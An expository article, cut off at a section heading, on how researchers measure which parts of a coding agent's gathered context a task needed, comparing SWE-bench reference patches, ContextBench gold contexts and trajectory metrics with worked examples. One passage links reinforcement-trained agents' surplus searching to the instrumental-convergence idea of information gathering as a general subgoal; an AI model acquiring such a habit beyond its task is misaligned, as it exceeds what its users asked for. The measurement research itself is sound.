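# Measuring how much of an agent's gathered context a task actually requires

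## What an agent gathers and what needing it means

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project in steps, calling tools such as file readers, searches and test runners until it submits a change. Agents commonly read far more code than they change, and researchers have several ways of measuring how much of that reading a task required. These measures often disagree, partly because of differences between models and benchmarks, but much of the disagreement arises because researchers use "needed" in different senses.

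### One issue, from report to patch

In an invented issue, a user of an accounting program reports that exported files are missing their last row. The agent receives the text of this report and access to the repository, which holds all the project's code. The model runs inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and returns their results.

The agent searches for "export" and gets a list of matching lines. It opens `export.py`, which writes the files, and sees that it fetches rows page by page through a function in `pager.py`. It opens `pager.py` to learn how the function numbers pages, and `test_export.py` to learn what the output should be. It also opens the README, a configuration file, the command-line code, a database model, an older exporter and the changelog. Then it edits one line of `export.py`, runs the tests and submits a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add.

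The trajectory is the full record of these actions and what each returned. The gathered context is everything the agent retrieved from the repository, which here means nine files and some search results.

How much an agent gathers depends partly on its scaffold. SWE-agent (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) has purpose-built commands for searching, viewing and editing. The later mini-SWE-agent offers only a command line. According to *SWE-MILE* (2026), Agentless replaces the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of finding the code, repairing it and validating the repair. The model therefore has much less control over when to stop looking.

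A research agent runs the same kind of loop with a search engine and a collection of documents or web pages, and finishes with a written answer. A project's test suite cannot check this answer, so evaluators compare it with a reference answer or have a judge score it.

### How the benchmarks build and score their tasks

Much of the evidence on coding agents comes from SWE-bench and its descendants. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started from about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, in 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests without and with the rest of the developers' change, and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

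For each task, the model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, but not the reference patch, which is the change the developers made to resolve the issue. The benchmark's software then applies the model's patch and runs the tests that went from failing to passing with the developers' fix, along with others (a median of 51) that check whether existing functions still work. The task counts as resolved only if all these tests pass, but the model's patch doesn't have to resemble the developers'. The resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved.

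The average SWE-bench codebase has 3,010 non-test files, and the average reference patch edits 1.7 of them. An agent therefore has to find the few files it needs to edit among thousands, and the resolve rate does not measure how many files it opened to find them.

Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) lists vague issues, misleading tests and fragile environments among the faults that led OpenAI to release SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks vetted by professional developers. Later benchmarks add other programming languages and longer tasks. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) names SWE-bench Pro and SWE-Lancer among the harder ones. In the original paper's main test, Claude 2 had the top score, 1.96%, working from retrieved files without tools. SWE-agent reached 12.5% in 2024. *What Context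 Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (Sam-Bodden, 2026) notes that by 2026 frontier agents resolved a large fraction of SWE-bench Verified.

### Why anyone would measure need

Cost is the most obvious reason. Models process text in tokens, which are short fragments of words, and each new call to the model includes the conversation so far. Suppose an agent opens a 2,000-token file at step 5 of a 30-step run. The model then processes the file 25 more times, which adds 50,000 tokens. Caching lowers the price but, as *FlowPlan* (2026) points out, doesn't reduce the number of tokens processed.

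*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang et al., 2026) ran eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Input tokens made up most of the cost. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, but accuracy rose only modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. The expensive runs contained more repeated views and edits of the same file. This does not prove that the reading did harm, since an agent that is stuck will both read more and fail more.

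Experiments that deliberately change the input provide better evidence that surplus material can distract a model. Jimenez and colleagues filled Claude 2's prompt with files from a keyword search and raised the limit from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens. The average share of the right files included in the prompt rose from about 30% to 51%, yet the resolve rate fell from 1.96% to 1.22%. Claude 2 is weak by today's standards, and at such low rates the difference amounts to a handful of tasks. *CORVUS* (2026) cites similar findings from later work, including that longer inputs can lower performance even when retrieval is perfect.

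Surplus tool use can hurt newer models as well. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) selected the grade-school maths problems that a model solved at least half the time without tools. When six frontier models could use tools on those problems, their average accuracy dropped from 93.2% to 86.4%, although Claude Haiku 4.5 improved slightly. Part of the drop may be a selection effect, because the same tool-free runs seem to have been used both to select the problems and to set the baseline. A problem that a model solved by luck would be classed as easy, and the model would be more likely to fail it on the next attempt.

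Choi, Han and Lee (2026), in *JET*, describe one run on a question about a code repository in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored higher when forced to answer after its third tool call than after 26 more. But the paper's average scores level off while many runs go on exploring, so most of the later calls look useless rather than damaging.

The remaining reason is how agents are trained. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If only a correct final answer earns reward, an extra search is not penalised and sometimes helps. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent this way, and the number of runs without any search fell almost to zero by step 50. As training went on, the share of searches made after the agent already had enough evidence rose to about half. Zeng and colleagues saw the number of tool-using turns rise by 65% over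 a comparable course of training.

Such agents may develop a general habit of gathering information that persists even where the information has no use. This possibility is related to an older idea in AI safety, the instrumental convergence thesis. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes it as the claim that some subgoals are useful for achieving almost any final goal. Knowing more about one's surroundings is a natural candidate for such a subgoal. But heavy gathering may also have more ordinary explanations, such as imitation of thorough examples or reasonable caution, and a measure that overstates waste would make an agent's habit of gathering information look stronger than it is.

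### Four meanings of "needed"

Under the simplest definition, a task needed a file if the developers changed it. The reference patch shows which files changed in every task, so identifying them takes no extra work. In the export example, only `export.py` counts, although the agent could hardly have written the fix without learning from `pager.py` how the pages work. Jimenez and colleagues noted this limit when they tested oracle localization, in which they told the model which code the reference patch changes so that it didn't have to search. They warned that the edited files alone may not show how the code interacts with parts the model has not seen.

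A context as a whole is sufficient for a given model if the model can complete the task from it without gathering more. *ContextBench* (2026) had human annotators apply this idea. They started from the reference patch, traced the code it depends on, and checked whether GPT-5 could produce a passing patch from that material alone in about five attempts. A second annotator then removed whatever looked redundant. The result is a gold context, the set of files, functions or lines that a benchmark labels as needed.

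Sufficiency alone rules out very little, because a sufficient set usually remains sufficient when someone adds an extra file such as the changelog. Some researchers therefore look for a minimal sufficient context, which stops being sufficient if any single piece is removed. Sufficiency also depends on the model. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, the agent could answer 12.7% of the questions without searching at training step 100, and 24.3% of the same questions at step 300.

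What an agent needs also depends on whether it is finding the place to edit or making the edit, two jobs that Sam-Bodden separates. With oracle localization on 70 multi-file tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 25 when it saw little beyond the code to edit and 19 when it saw the whole files. The difference is not statistically significant, and the shorter version also revealed where in each file to edit. Still, the rest of those files did not visibly help with the editing. The comparison does not test whether an agent without the oracle could have found the place to edit while reading so little.

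Another sense of need is causal, and it applies to one piece at a time. Write C for the gathered context and c for a piece of it. The contribution of c is

P(success | C) − P(success | C without c).

Suppose the model fixes the export bug in 80 of 100 runs with all nine files in view, in 50 without `pager.py`, and in 80 without the changelog. Then `pager.py` adds 0.3 to the success rate and the changelog adds nothing. Removing material and rerunning the task this way is called an ablation.

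The formula can undervalue pieces of context that substitute for each other. If `test_export.py` and the older exporter both show the expected format, removing either one alone changes nothing, so the formula gives each a contribution of zero. But removing both may cause the fix to fail.

The other difficulty is that outcomes vary by chance. Sam-Bodden repeated one condition with identical inputs and the model's randomness setting at zero, and 6 of the 70 tasks (about 9%) still changed outcome. One rerun without a file is therefore almost no evidence of whether the task needs it. Even with 100 runs with the file, 100 without it, and a success rate near 80%, the difference has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, so a file that adds five points would be indistinguishable from noise.

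In the last sense, an agent needed a file if looking at it was worth the effort, given what the agent knew beforehand. A file can be needed in this sense and no other. The usual scores come before that case because most published results use them.

### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of the gathered context that is in the gold context. Recall is the share of the gold context that the agent gathered. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.

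In the export run, the agent read nine files. Three of them (`export.py`, `pager.py` and `test_export.py`) were needed in the sense of sufficiency, and the fix changed one. The table also includes a second, hastier run in which the agent opened only `export.py`.

| Run and yardstick | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine files read, three needed | 3/9 = 0.33 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Nine files read, one changed | 1/9 = 0.11 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0.20 |
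| One file read, three needed | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.50 |

Precision for the same nine reads is three times lower when measured against the changed file than against the needed files, because eight reads count as surplus in the first case and six in the second. The agents in the first and last rows have equal F1 scores, even though one had everything it needed plus six extra files and the other lacked two thirds of what it needed. Measuring excess therefore requires reporting precision and recall separately.

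Precision also depends on the unit of counting. *ContextBench* scored the context that agents submitted just before writing their patches. For GPT-5 in mini-SWE-agent, precision was 0.71 by files but 0.30 by lines, because opening the right file still brings in many lines that nobody marked as needed. The reported file-level F1 was 0.63, but calculating F1 from the average precision and recall gives about 0.70. The benchmark may compute F1 for each task and then take the mean, which would be expected to give a lower figure, so one column of such a table can't be reliably calculated from the others.

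### Hindsight and foresight

Every score in that table is based on the finished task, but the agent had to choose what to read before it knew where the bug was.

Suppose an agent has narrowed a bug down to two files and assigns a probability of 0.7 to file A and 0.3 to file B. A fix in the wrong file carries a loss of 10, in some unit that covers tokens, delay and a failed task. Reading B carries a loss of 1 and shows which file has the bug. If the agent skips B, its best option is to fix A, with an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3. If it reads B, it always fixes the right file, and the expected loss falls to 1.

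Decision theorists call the underlying quantity the value of information. Ronald Howard described it in 1966 in "Information Value Theory", using the example of a construction company deciding what to pay for advance knowledge of a rival's bid. The value is the expected result of the best decision with the information, minus the expected result of the best decision without it. Here that difference is 3, and the look costs 1. By this definition, information that could not change the decision has no value, however relevant it seems.

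In the 70% of runs where the bug was in A, the agent read B, found nothing wrong and made the fix it would have made anyway. In hindsight, B counts as unneeded by both the reference patch and the ablation, because the patch does not touch B and a model that never saw B would have succeeded just as often. Yet over 100 issues with these odds, the total loss is 100 for an agent that always reads B and 300 for one that never does.

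The two views can differ by much more than that. With these values, reading B is worthwhile whenever the probability that it is needed exceeds 0.1. If an agent faced a long series of cases at 0.11, it would be right to read B every time, yet 89% of those reads would look wasted. An agent can therefore have very low precision even if it opens every file for good reason.

Quick feedback has the opposite effect. Coding agents can run tests, so a wrong fix may only mean noticing the failure and starting again. If that loss is 2 instead of 10, skipping B has an expected loss of 0.6, which is less than the effort of reading it. Judged beforehand, reading B first is then the worse choice, even in the 30% of runs where the bug turns out to be there.

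For the question of habit, gathering is excessive when it continues beyond what the task called for, judged by what the agent knew at the time. Few measures judge it that way. Choi and colleagues, for instance, force an answer after every step, find the earliest step with the highest score, and count all later tool calls as over-exploration. They score each answer against a reference answer that the agent never had. Their method therefore shows that a run could have stopped earlier without loss, but not that the agent had grounds to stop.

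To judge the grounds, an observer needs to know the penalties for checking and the probabilities, but an ordinary trajectory contains no reliable probabilities. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, built small tasks in which both are explicit. In one task, a prize sits in one of several boxes, and each check before the final choice multiplies the reward by γ, which is below 1. The best policy is to choose a box once its probability of holding the prize is above γ, and otherwise to check the most likely box. They compare a check to writing a unit test and the final choice to fixing the bug directly.

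When the prompt stated the probabilities, even Qwen3-8B could follow this policy. On more realistic tasks, where the model had to estimate them itself, neither prompting nor reinforcement learning produced the best behaviour. Inaccurate estimates were a large part of the problem. On a set of factual questions, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a correction fitted on separate data reduced it to 0.029. An agent with the uncorrected gap may read too much or too little even if it acts sensibly on its own estimates.

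## The code that was changed as the yardstick

Every SWE-bench task comes with a record of what the developers changed, and most researchers who measure how well agents find code treat that record as the right answer. The record leaves little doubt about what the developers did, but it is much less clear whether it also shows what an agent had to read.

### From a patch to a list of locations

A patch lists each file it changes, gives the line numbers of each change and often shows the name of the surrounding function. A short program can extract the edit locations from it as sets of files, functions and lines. Researchers call these oracle locations when they give them to a model as a hint, and gold or ground-truth locations when they score a model against them. In SWE-bench, the average reference patch changes 3.0 functions and 32.8 lines.

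The practice goes back to the original SWE-bench experiments. Jimenez and colleagues chose the files for each prompt with a keyword search. To see how much the search affected the result, they also gave the models exactly the files that the reference patch edits, a setting they called "oracle" retrieval. Claude 2 resolved 4.8% of the tasks in this setting, compared with just under 2% with the keyword search. With a limit of 27,000 tokens, the search had missed every edited file in almost half of the tasks. Claude 2 resolved 5.9% when the prompt showed only the edited lines of those files and 15 lines on either side.

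Jimenez and colleagues intended the oracle for analysis. They warned that the edited files may not contain all the necessary context, and noted that an engineer starting on an issue may not know which files will have to change. Later issue-localization benchmarks nevertheless typically use the locations modified by the fix as ground truth, rather than all the locations that may be relevant to the issue, according to *NINJA* (2026).

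### Scoring a ranked list

Localization means identifying the code that has to change. A localization tool usually returns a list of locations ranked from most to least suspicious. The metrics for scoring such lists are older than language-model agents. *A literature review on different types of empirically evaluated bug localization approaches* (Zamfirov, 2022) defines the four common ones.

In a variant of the export bug, the project has only five files, and the developers changed two of them, `export.py` and `pager.py`. A tool ranks the files in this order: `cli.py`, `export.py`, `models.py`, `config.py`, `pager.py`. The changed files are at ranks 2 and 5.

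| Score | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k accuracy | Is a changed file among the first k? | None in the first 1, one in the first 3 | Top-1: 0, top-3: 1 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the rank of the first changed file | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Average precision | Mean of the precision at each changed file's rank | (1/2 + 2/5) / 2 | 0.45 |
| EXAM | Share of the code a reader examines to reach the first fault | 2/5 | 40% |

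Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) and mean average precision (MAP) are the averages of reciprocal rank and average precision over all the bugs in a test set. Reciprocal rank would stay at 0.50 wherever `pager.py` ranked below `export.py`, but average precision would rise if `pager.py` moved up. EXAM normally counts program statements instead of files, and a lower score is better.

The same label can stand for different calculations. *FlexFL* (2024) uses top-N in the usual sense, counting a success if at least one buggy element is among the first N. In *LocAgent*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) count a task as a success at k only if the first k places contain every changed location, so the list above would fail at 3 and pass at 5. In *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025), Top@k means that at least one of k separate attempts names the exact set of buggy lines. EXAM varies too. *FLIMs*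 (2025) divides the rank by the number of executable statements, as in the table. *Improving Debugging in Verification-Aware Languages Through Automated Fault Localization* (2026) counts only the wrong lines ahead of the fault and divides by one less than the number of candidates, which would change the 40% to 25%.

All of these scores are based only on the list the agent submits, so an agent that opened two files and an agent that opened all five could submit the same list and score the same. EXAM measures the effort of an imagined reader who goes down the finished list, not the effort of the agent.

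### What recent systems score

Localization scores are now high for files but still lower for smaller units of code. Chen and colleagues built LocAgent, which turns a repository into a graph of files, classes and functions, linked where one contains, imports, calls or inherits from another. They tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, after removing 26 tasks whose patches modify no existing function. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, LocAgent's top five results included every changed file in 94.2% of tasks and every changed function in 73.4%. On the same benchmark, *IssueExec* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's first choice covered an average of 70.1% of the changed files but only 41.1% of the changed functions.

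The drop continues at the level of lines. *SHERLOC* (Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) gave the open model Qwen3-235B four tools for viewing and searching code. On SWE-bench Verified, the model's top-ranked file covered 81.3% of the changed files on average after fewer than five turns, but its predicted line ranges covered only 41.3% of the changed ones. Some of the success with files also comes from repositories the model memorized in training.

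*Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization* (Al Awad and Ivanov, 2026) tested five fairly small open models that explored repositories with read-only commands, and recorded their effort as well as the files they listed. It used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 500 from 153 other repositories. GLM-4.7-Flash did best, with at least one changed file among its first three for 77.6% of the SWE-bench tasks and 84.0% of the others. That score is lenient because one changed file is enough, even when the fix changed several. Fixes in the second group changed 2.27 files on average, and GLM's first three files covered only 66.7% of them. GLM named the exact set in 43.0% of tasks.

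On the SWE-bench tasks, GLM took 27 steps and 233,000 tokens on average. Qwen3-30B-A3B took fewer than five steps and 11,000 tokens, and still had a changed file among its first three in 69.3% of tasks. GLM's rate was 8 percentage points higher, but it used about 21 times as many tokens. This comparison covers both how much each model read and how often it found a changed file, while a localization score alone covers only the second. It doesn't show that GLM wasted 95% of its tokens, because a different model made the short runs, and GLM might have found much less in five steps.

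A high score is also weak evidence that the agent can fix the bug. Chen and colleagues replaced the localization step of Agentless, the fixed-sequence system, with their own and kept its editing method. The share of tasks with every changed function in the top five rose from 58.4% to 73.4%, but the share of issues solved at the first attempt rose only from 26.3% to 27.9%.

Tamoyan and colleagues looked at 371 tasks in which their system had named all the right files and no others, so every file-level score was perfect. They gave the system's findings to repair agents in ten combinations of model and scaffold. The agents resolved 82.5% of the tasks where the predicted lines covered the whole change and 59.9% of the rest. I expect part of this gap comes from small fixes, which are easier both to cover and to write.

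A file name also doesn't explain the bug. Tamoyan and colleagues' system writes a diagnosis for each location, and GPT-5.2 rated these diagnoses after being shown the reference patch. Where the rating was low, giving the findings to Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands scaffold reduced its resolve rate from 38.5% to 31.3%.

### Search, read and edit

Researchers have to compare the reference patch with the whole trajectory to learn how much an agent looked at. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called TRAJEVAL, which takes a trajectory and a reference patch and outputs six numbers.

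The program first extracts the changed files and functions from the reference patch, then classifies each tool call in the trajectory as viewing, editing or something else. This yields the files the agent viewed (search), the functions that appeared in the tools' output (read) and the functions the agent edited (edit). Kim and colleagues calculate precision and recall for each of these three stages against the reference patch.

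In the original export run, search precision is again 1/9 and search recall is 1. Suppose the agent read 60 functions in the nine files, edited the right one, and added a test function. Read precision is then 1/60, edit precision is 1/2, and recall is 1 at both stages. All three precision scores are well below 1 even though the agent solved the task.

Kim and colleagues applied the method to 16,758 trajectories. They came from GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and five Qwen3 models in three scaffolds, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 382 tasks in four programming languages from PolyBench Verified. The SWE-bench reference patches changed an average of 1.4 files and 2.1 functions. These are the average scores on SWE-bench Verified:

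| Stage | Score | SWE-agent | OpenHands | LiveSWEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Recall | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Search | Precision | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Read | Recall | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Read | Precision | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Edit | Recall | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Edit | Precision | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Agents usually found the files that needed to change, but about nine in ten of the files they viewed did not need to change. Kim and colleagues conclude that agents inspect 8 to 12 times more files than necessary. This follows only if the files an agent needs to inspect are limited to those that need to change.

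The read scores depend heavily on how tools display code. A file in the reference patch contains 102 functions on average, of which the fix changes one or two. An agent that opened only the right file and viewed all of it would have a read precision below 0.02, lower than any value in the table.

Edit precision is low partly for a similar reason. Agents often write tests for their fixes, which is good practice, but they get no credit for it here because SWE-bench keeps the developers' tests separate from the reference patch. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) counted 11,640 pieces of test code in 6,728 agent patches for SWE-bench Verified and classed 99.8% of them as unneeded. Most were in test files that the benchmark resets before scoring.

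### Failures after reaching the right code

Recall is more useful for explaining failures. Kim and colleagues sorted each failed run by the first stage at which recall fell below 0.5. A run failed at search if the agent viewed fewer than half of the changed files, and at reading if the agent got past search but viewed fewer than half of the changed functions. If the agent viewed at least half of those functions but edited fewer than half, it chose the wrong target. In the remaining runs, the agent edited at least half of the changed functions but still submitted a patch that failed the tests.

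For the five more capable models, this last group made up 60–69% of failures on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and OpenHands. It remained the largest group for all five in SWE-agent when Kim and colleagues moved the threshold to 0.3 or 0.7. On PolyBench, however, GPT-5 in SWE-agent had 31% of its failures in this group and 41% at the reading stage, so the result may not carry over to less familiar projects.

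"Edited the right functions" also overstates the accuracy of some of these edits. Kim and colleagues examined the 914 such failures from SWE-agent more closely and attributed 17.6% to edits in the wrong function of the right file. Excluding those cases would lower the share for GPT-5 from 68% to about 54% of its failures, which is still a majority.

The largest class, at 39.7%, is what Kim and colleagues call coherence collapse, in which an agent reaches the right code and then undoes or overwrites its own progress. In five runs, the agent wrote exactly the developers' fix and later spoiled it. All five intermediate versions passed the tests when the researchers submitted them.

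Another experiment measured how much it helps an agent to know which files matter. Whenever GPT-5 viewed a file from the reference patch, it received a message that the file was relevant. GPT-5 opened at least one such file unaided in 490 of 500 tasks, and the messages raised the resolve rate modestly, by 4.6 percentage points from 66.0%.

An agent can read all the code that the reference patch changes and still fail because it lacked a caller or a definition that the patch leaves unchanged. Perfect recall therefore doesn't show that an agent had read enough.

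### What the changed code leaves out

Definitions, callers and tests often determine what the new code must do but stay as they are, like `pager.py` in the original export example.

Unchanged code can also lead an agent to the code it needs to edit. Chen and colleagues let a small fine-tuned model see only direct neighbours each time it searched their code graph, and the share of tasks with every changed function in the top ten fell from 71.5% to 66.8%. When Tamoyan and colleagues removed the file viewer from their system, which could still search the code and see matching snippets, the F1 score on 100 tasks fell by 7.0 points. These losses are modest, but they came from restricting exploration that TRAJEVAL would mostly score as surplus.

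Kim and colleagues listed the files that at least five of six models had viewed on the same task, and about a quarter of those files were not in the reference patch. The models may have opened the files outside the patch because the task required them. They may also have opened them out of shared habit, especially as five of the six models belong to the Qwen3 family.

The reference patch can also include too much. Al Awad and Ivanov note that developers' commits often mix the fix with tests, configuration and supporting files. They describe their labels as a historical footprint of the resolution, which doesn't prove that every file in it was necessary.

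Kim and colleagues chose the strict reference deliberately. They argue that low precision can then only mean that the agent explored beyond what the patch required. But adding files to a reference can never lower precision, because the number of files the agent viewed stays the same. The strict reference therefore gives the lowest precision of any reference that contains the changed code. High precision against it would be good evidence of economical reading, but low precision could come from a wasteful agent or from one that had to read ten files to change one.

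### Whether correct patches change the same code

If a bug has several possible fixes, an agent that chose a different one from the reference patch would appear to have searched the wrong code. Kim and colleagues compared the functions that models edited in 350 tasks that at least two models had resolved. In every task, the successful models edited at least one function in common, and in 93.7% of tasks they edited exactly the same functions.

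The agreement is strong, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it comes from the easier tasks. A task that no model resolved provides no patches to compare, and hard tasks may well allow more varied fixes. They also report that the models changed entirely different files in 0.6% of tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a shared function in every task. Matching functions by name alone could produce such a result.

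Not all successful runs follow the reference, either. In 106 of them, or 8.6%, the agent edited less than 80% of the functions that the developers had changed. Kim and colleagues looked at ten runs with an edit recall of zero and found that some had fixed the bug by changing different code. In one Django task, the agent edited `contenttypes/fields.py` where the developers had edited `fields/__init__.py`.

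Passing the tests does not guarantee a correct patch, either. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified, produced by three systems. When the auditors ran all the developers' tests, 68 of the patches turned out to be wrong. Some of the agreement among "successful" models may therefore be on a faulty fix.

Even if every competent programmer fixed the export bug in the same function of `export.py`, they would all still have to learn how `pager.py` numbers its pages. The 93.7% is a good reason to trust the reference patch as a target for editing, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how much reading was excessive.

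### A wider reference

Kim and colleagues also tried a broader yardstick that adds the direct callers and callees of each changed function, along with the files that contain them. This yardstick has 11.7 times as many files, or about 12 for a fix that changes one. They regard it as an upper bound on what an agent could reasonably need to inspect, and the changed code as a lower bound.

Average search recall fell from 0.756 to 0.292 because agents rarely open every neighbour of the code they change, even when they succeed. As a result, 4,379 runs moved into the search-failure group, and the method could no longer separate the later kinds of failure. The models' ranking by recall stayed the same. Kim and colleagues take these results as support for the strict reference, which is a fair argument for diagnosing failures. An agent that resolves a task without opening most of the neighbouring files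 evidently did not need them all.

However, they do not report precision against the wider reference, which is the important number for measuring excess, but their averages allow a rough estimate. A recall of 0.292 on about 12 files means an agent opened three or four of them. Agents viewed about eight or nine files per run, so precision would be around 0.4, compared with 0.1 against the changed files alone. Multiplying averages this way probably gives too high a figure, because agents are likely to cover a smaller share of a larger reference.

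The trajectories are the same, so the gap between 0.1 and 0.4 comes entirely from the choice of yardstick. The true figure could be above 0.4, since an agent may need a configuration file, or a function two calls away, that both references omit. A call graph shows which pieces of code are connected, but someone still has to judge which connections matter to a particular fix.

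## Context that experts mark as needed

Someone who knows the code can judge which connections a fix depends on. For *ContextBench*, released in February 2026, a team at Nanjing University and University College London had software engineers judge this for 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. Their labels include much of the unchanged code that the reference patch leaves out. But the main scores based on these labels depend partly on what an agent reports having used, and can leave out much of what the agent read.

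### From the patch to the marked code

The team started with about 4,400 tasks from existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and PolyBench, and removed duplicates. They then dropped tasks that most models could solve, tasks on which strong and weak models did about equally well, and tasks that needed little context, which typically meant fewer than four separate pieces of code. A final check of the annotations left 1,136 tasks. The benchmark is therefore weighted towards tasks that need context from several places in the code.

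The annotators traced each patch's dependencies in an editor that jumps from a function or variable to its definition. For the export bug, they would start at the changed line in `export.py` and follow the call into `pager.py`. Their instructions were to mark only strictly necessary code. An annotation took about 40 minutes on average, so one pass over the whole benchmark would take roughly 760 hours.

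One failed run shows why the labels should include code that the fix leaves unchanged. In the Python library Requests, setting a session header to `None` sent the word "None" to the server instead of leaving the header out. An agent running in Prometheus, a scaffold that searches a graph of the repository, read two methods of the class that stores headers but not the constructor. Its patch passed the constructor a kind of input it could not handle, and 26 tests failed. The developers' fix adds one line elsewhere, so an agent could have found all the code they changed and still made this mistake.

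The marked code counted as sufficient if GPT-5, working from that code alone, produced at least one passing patch in five attempts. A second annotator then trimmed the code, and what remained had to meet the same standard.

The finished gold contexts average 4.0 files, 20 functions or similar definitions, and 460 lines, while the average SWE-bench reference patch covers 1.7 files and 32.8 lines. The two sets of tasks differ, but a reference that includes the code a patch depends on is clearly much larger than one that includes only the patch.

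### Testing the labels

Requiring only one success in five attempts is lenient. If GPT-5 could fix an issue from the marked code only 20% of the time, it would still have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of passing. The team intended the check to show only that a fix is possible from this material, and passing it doesn't show that a model could work from the material reliably.

GPT-5 might also have passed some tasks because it remembered the fix from its training data. Repeating the test without the marked code would show how much that code contributes. *VulContextBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports this control for a related benchmark in security review. Agents receive a commit, which is a recorded change to a project, and decide whether it introduces a vulnerability. The benchmark has 111 such commits, each with a gold context that a human annotator reviewed. GPT-5.5 identified the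 vulnerability in 27.0% of samples when it saw only the commit, and in 75.1% when it also saw the gold context. The gold contexts evidently contain much of what the model was missing, but it still failed in a quarter of the samples, so some of them may not be sufficient.

It is harder to establish whether the labels contain too much. *ContextBench* doesn't claim that its gold contexts are minimal, and it warns that code outside them may also be helpful. It relies on the second annotator to spot redundant code. Testing whether each of the 23,116 marked blocks is needed, by deleting them one at a time and making five attempts without each, would have taken about 116,000 runs. Surplus code in a gold context makes an agent's precision look too high, and missing code makes it look too low.

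The team also checked whether the labels depend on which correct patch the annotators start from. For 82 tasks, they took patches that were written differently but did the same thing, and traced a gold context from each. The average Jaccard similarity between the contexts (the number of elements two sets share divided by the number that appear in either) was 0.95. Two contexts would have this similarity if one had 20 blocks and the other had 19 of them.

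This is good evidence that small differences in how a patch is written don't matter, but weaker evidence that the labels are right. Equivalent patches tend to call the same code, and the team used the same tracing procedure each time. If that procedure always missed some kind of dependency, both contexts would lack it and the similarity would remain high. A stronger test would use fixes that take different approaches, or compare the labels with labels from another source, such as successful runs.

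### Three measures of how a run unfolds

Precision and recall do not depend on the order in which the agent found the code, so the benchmark adds three measures that use the whole trajectory. Let G be the gold context, V(t) the material viewed at step t, A(t) everything viewed up to and including step t, T the number of viewing steps, and F the final context recorded for the run. Vertical bars denote the number of elements in a set.

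Coverage over time, or AUC-Cov, is the average recall over all the steps. A high value means that the agent found the needed code early:

AUC-Cov = (1/T) × Σ |A(t) ∩ G| / |G|, for t = 1 to T

Redundancy is the average share of each step's material that the agent had already seen:

Redundancy = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ |V(t) ∩ A(t − 1)| / |V(t)|, for t = 2 to T

Evidence drop is the share of the needed code that the agent viewed but left out of its final context:

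Evidence drop = 1 − |F ∩ G| / |A(T) ∩ G|

Suppose the agent in the original export example read its nine files in four steps, reading two of them more than once. The needed files are again `export.py`, `pager.py` and `test_export.py`.

| Step | Files viewed | Needed files seen so far | Share of this step already seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `export.py`, README | 1/3 | – |
| 2 | `export.py`, `pager.py` | 2/3 | 1/2 |
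| 3 | Configuration file, command-line code, database model, older exporter, changelog | 2/3 | 0/5 |
| 4 | `pager.py`, `test_export.py` | 3/3 | 1/2 |

AUC-Cov is (1/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 1) / 4 = 0.67, and redundancy is (1/2 + 0 + 1/2) / 3 = 0.33. If the final context contains only `export.py` and `pager.py`, evidence drop is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33.

ContextBench's *Metrics* documentation page defines redundancy differently, as the total repeated material divided by all the material viewed, which here gives 2/11, or 0.18. Redundancy also depends on the unit. In a sample result for a six-step run, ContextBench's *Quick Start* guide lists a redundancy of 0.50 by file and 0.12 by exact stretch of code, since an agent that reads two different parts of one file repeats the file but not the code.

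None of the three measures can detect the most obvious kind of excess, which is reading irrelevant files after finding all the needed context. Suppose the agent continues for four more steps and opens one new, irrelevant file in each. Recall is already 1, so every extra step raises the average, and AUC-Cov improves from 0.67 to 0.83. Redundancy also improves, falling from 0.33 to 0.14, because the new files repeat nothing. Evidence drop doesn't change if the final context stays the same.

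### What the agent lists as its context

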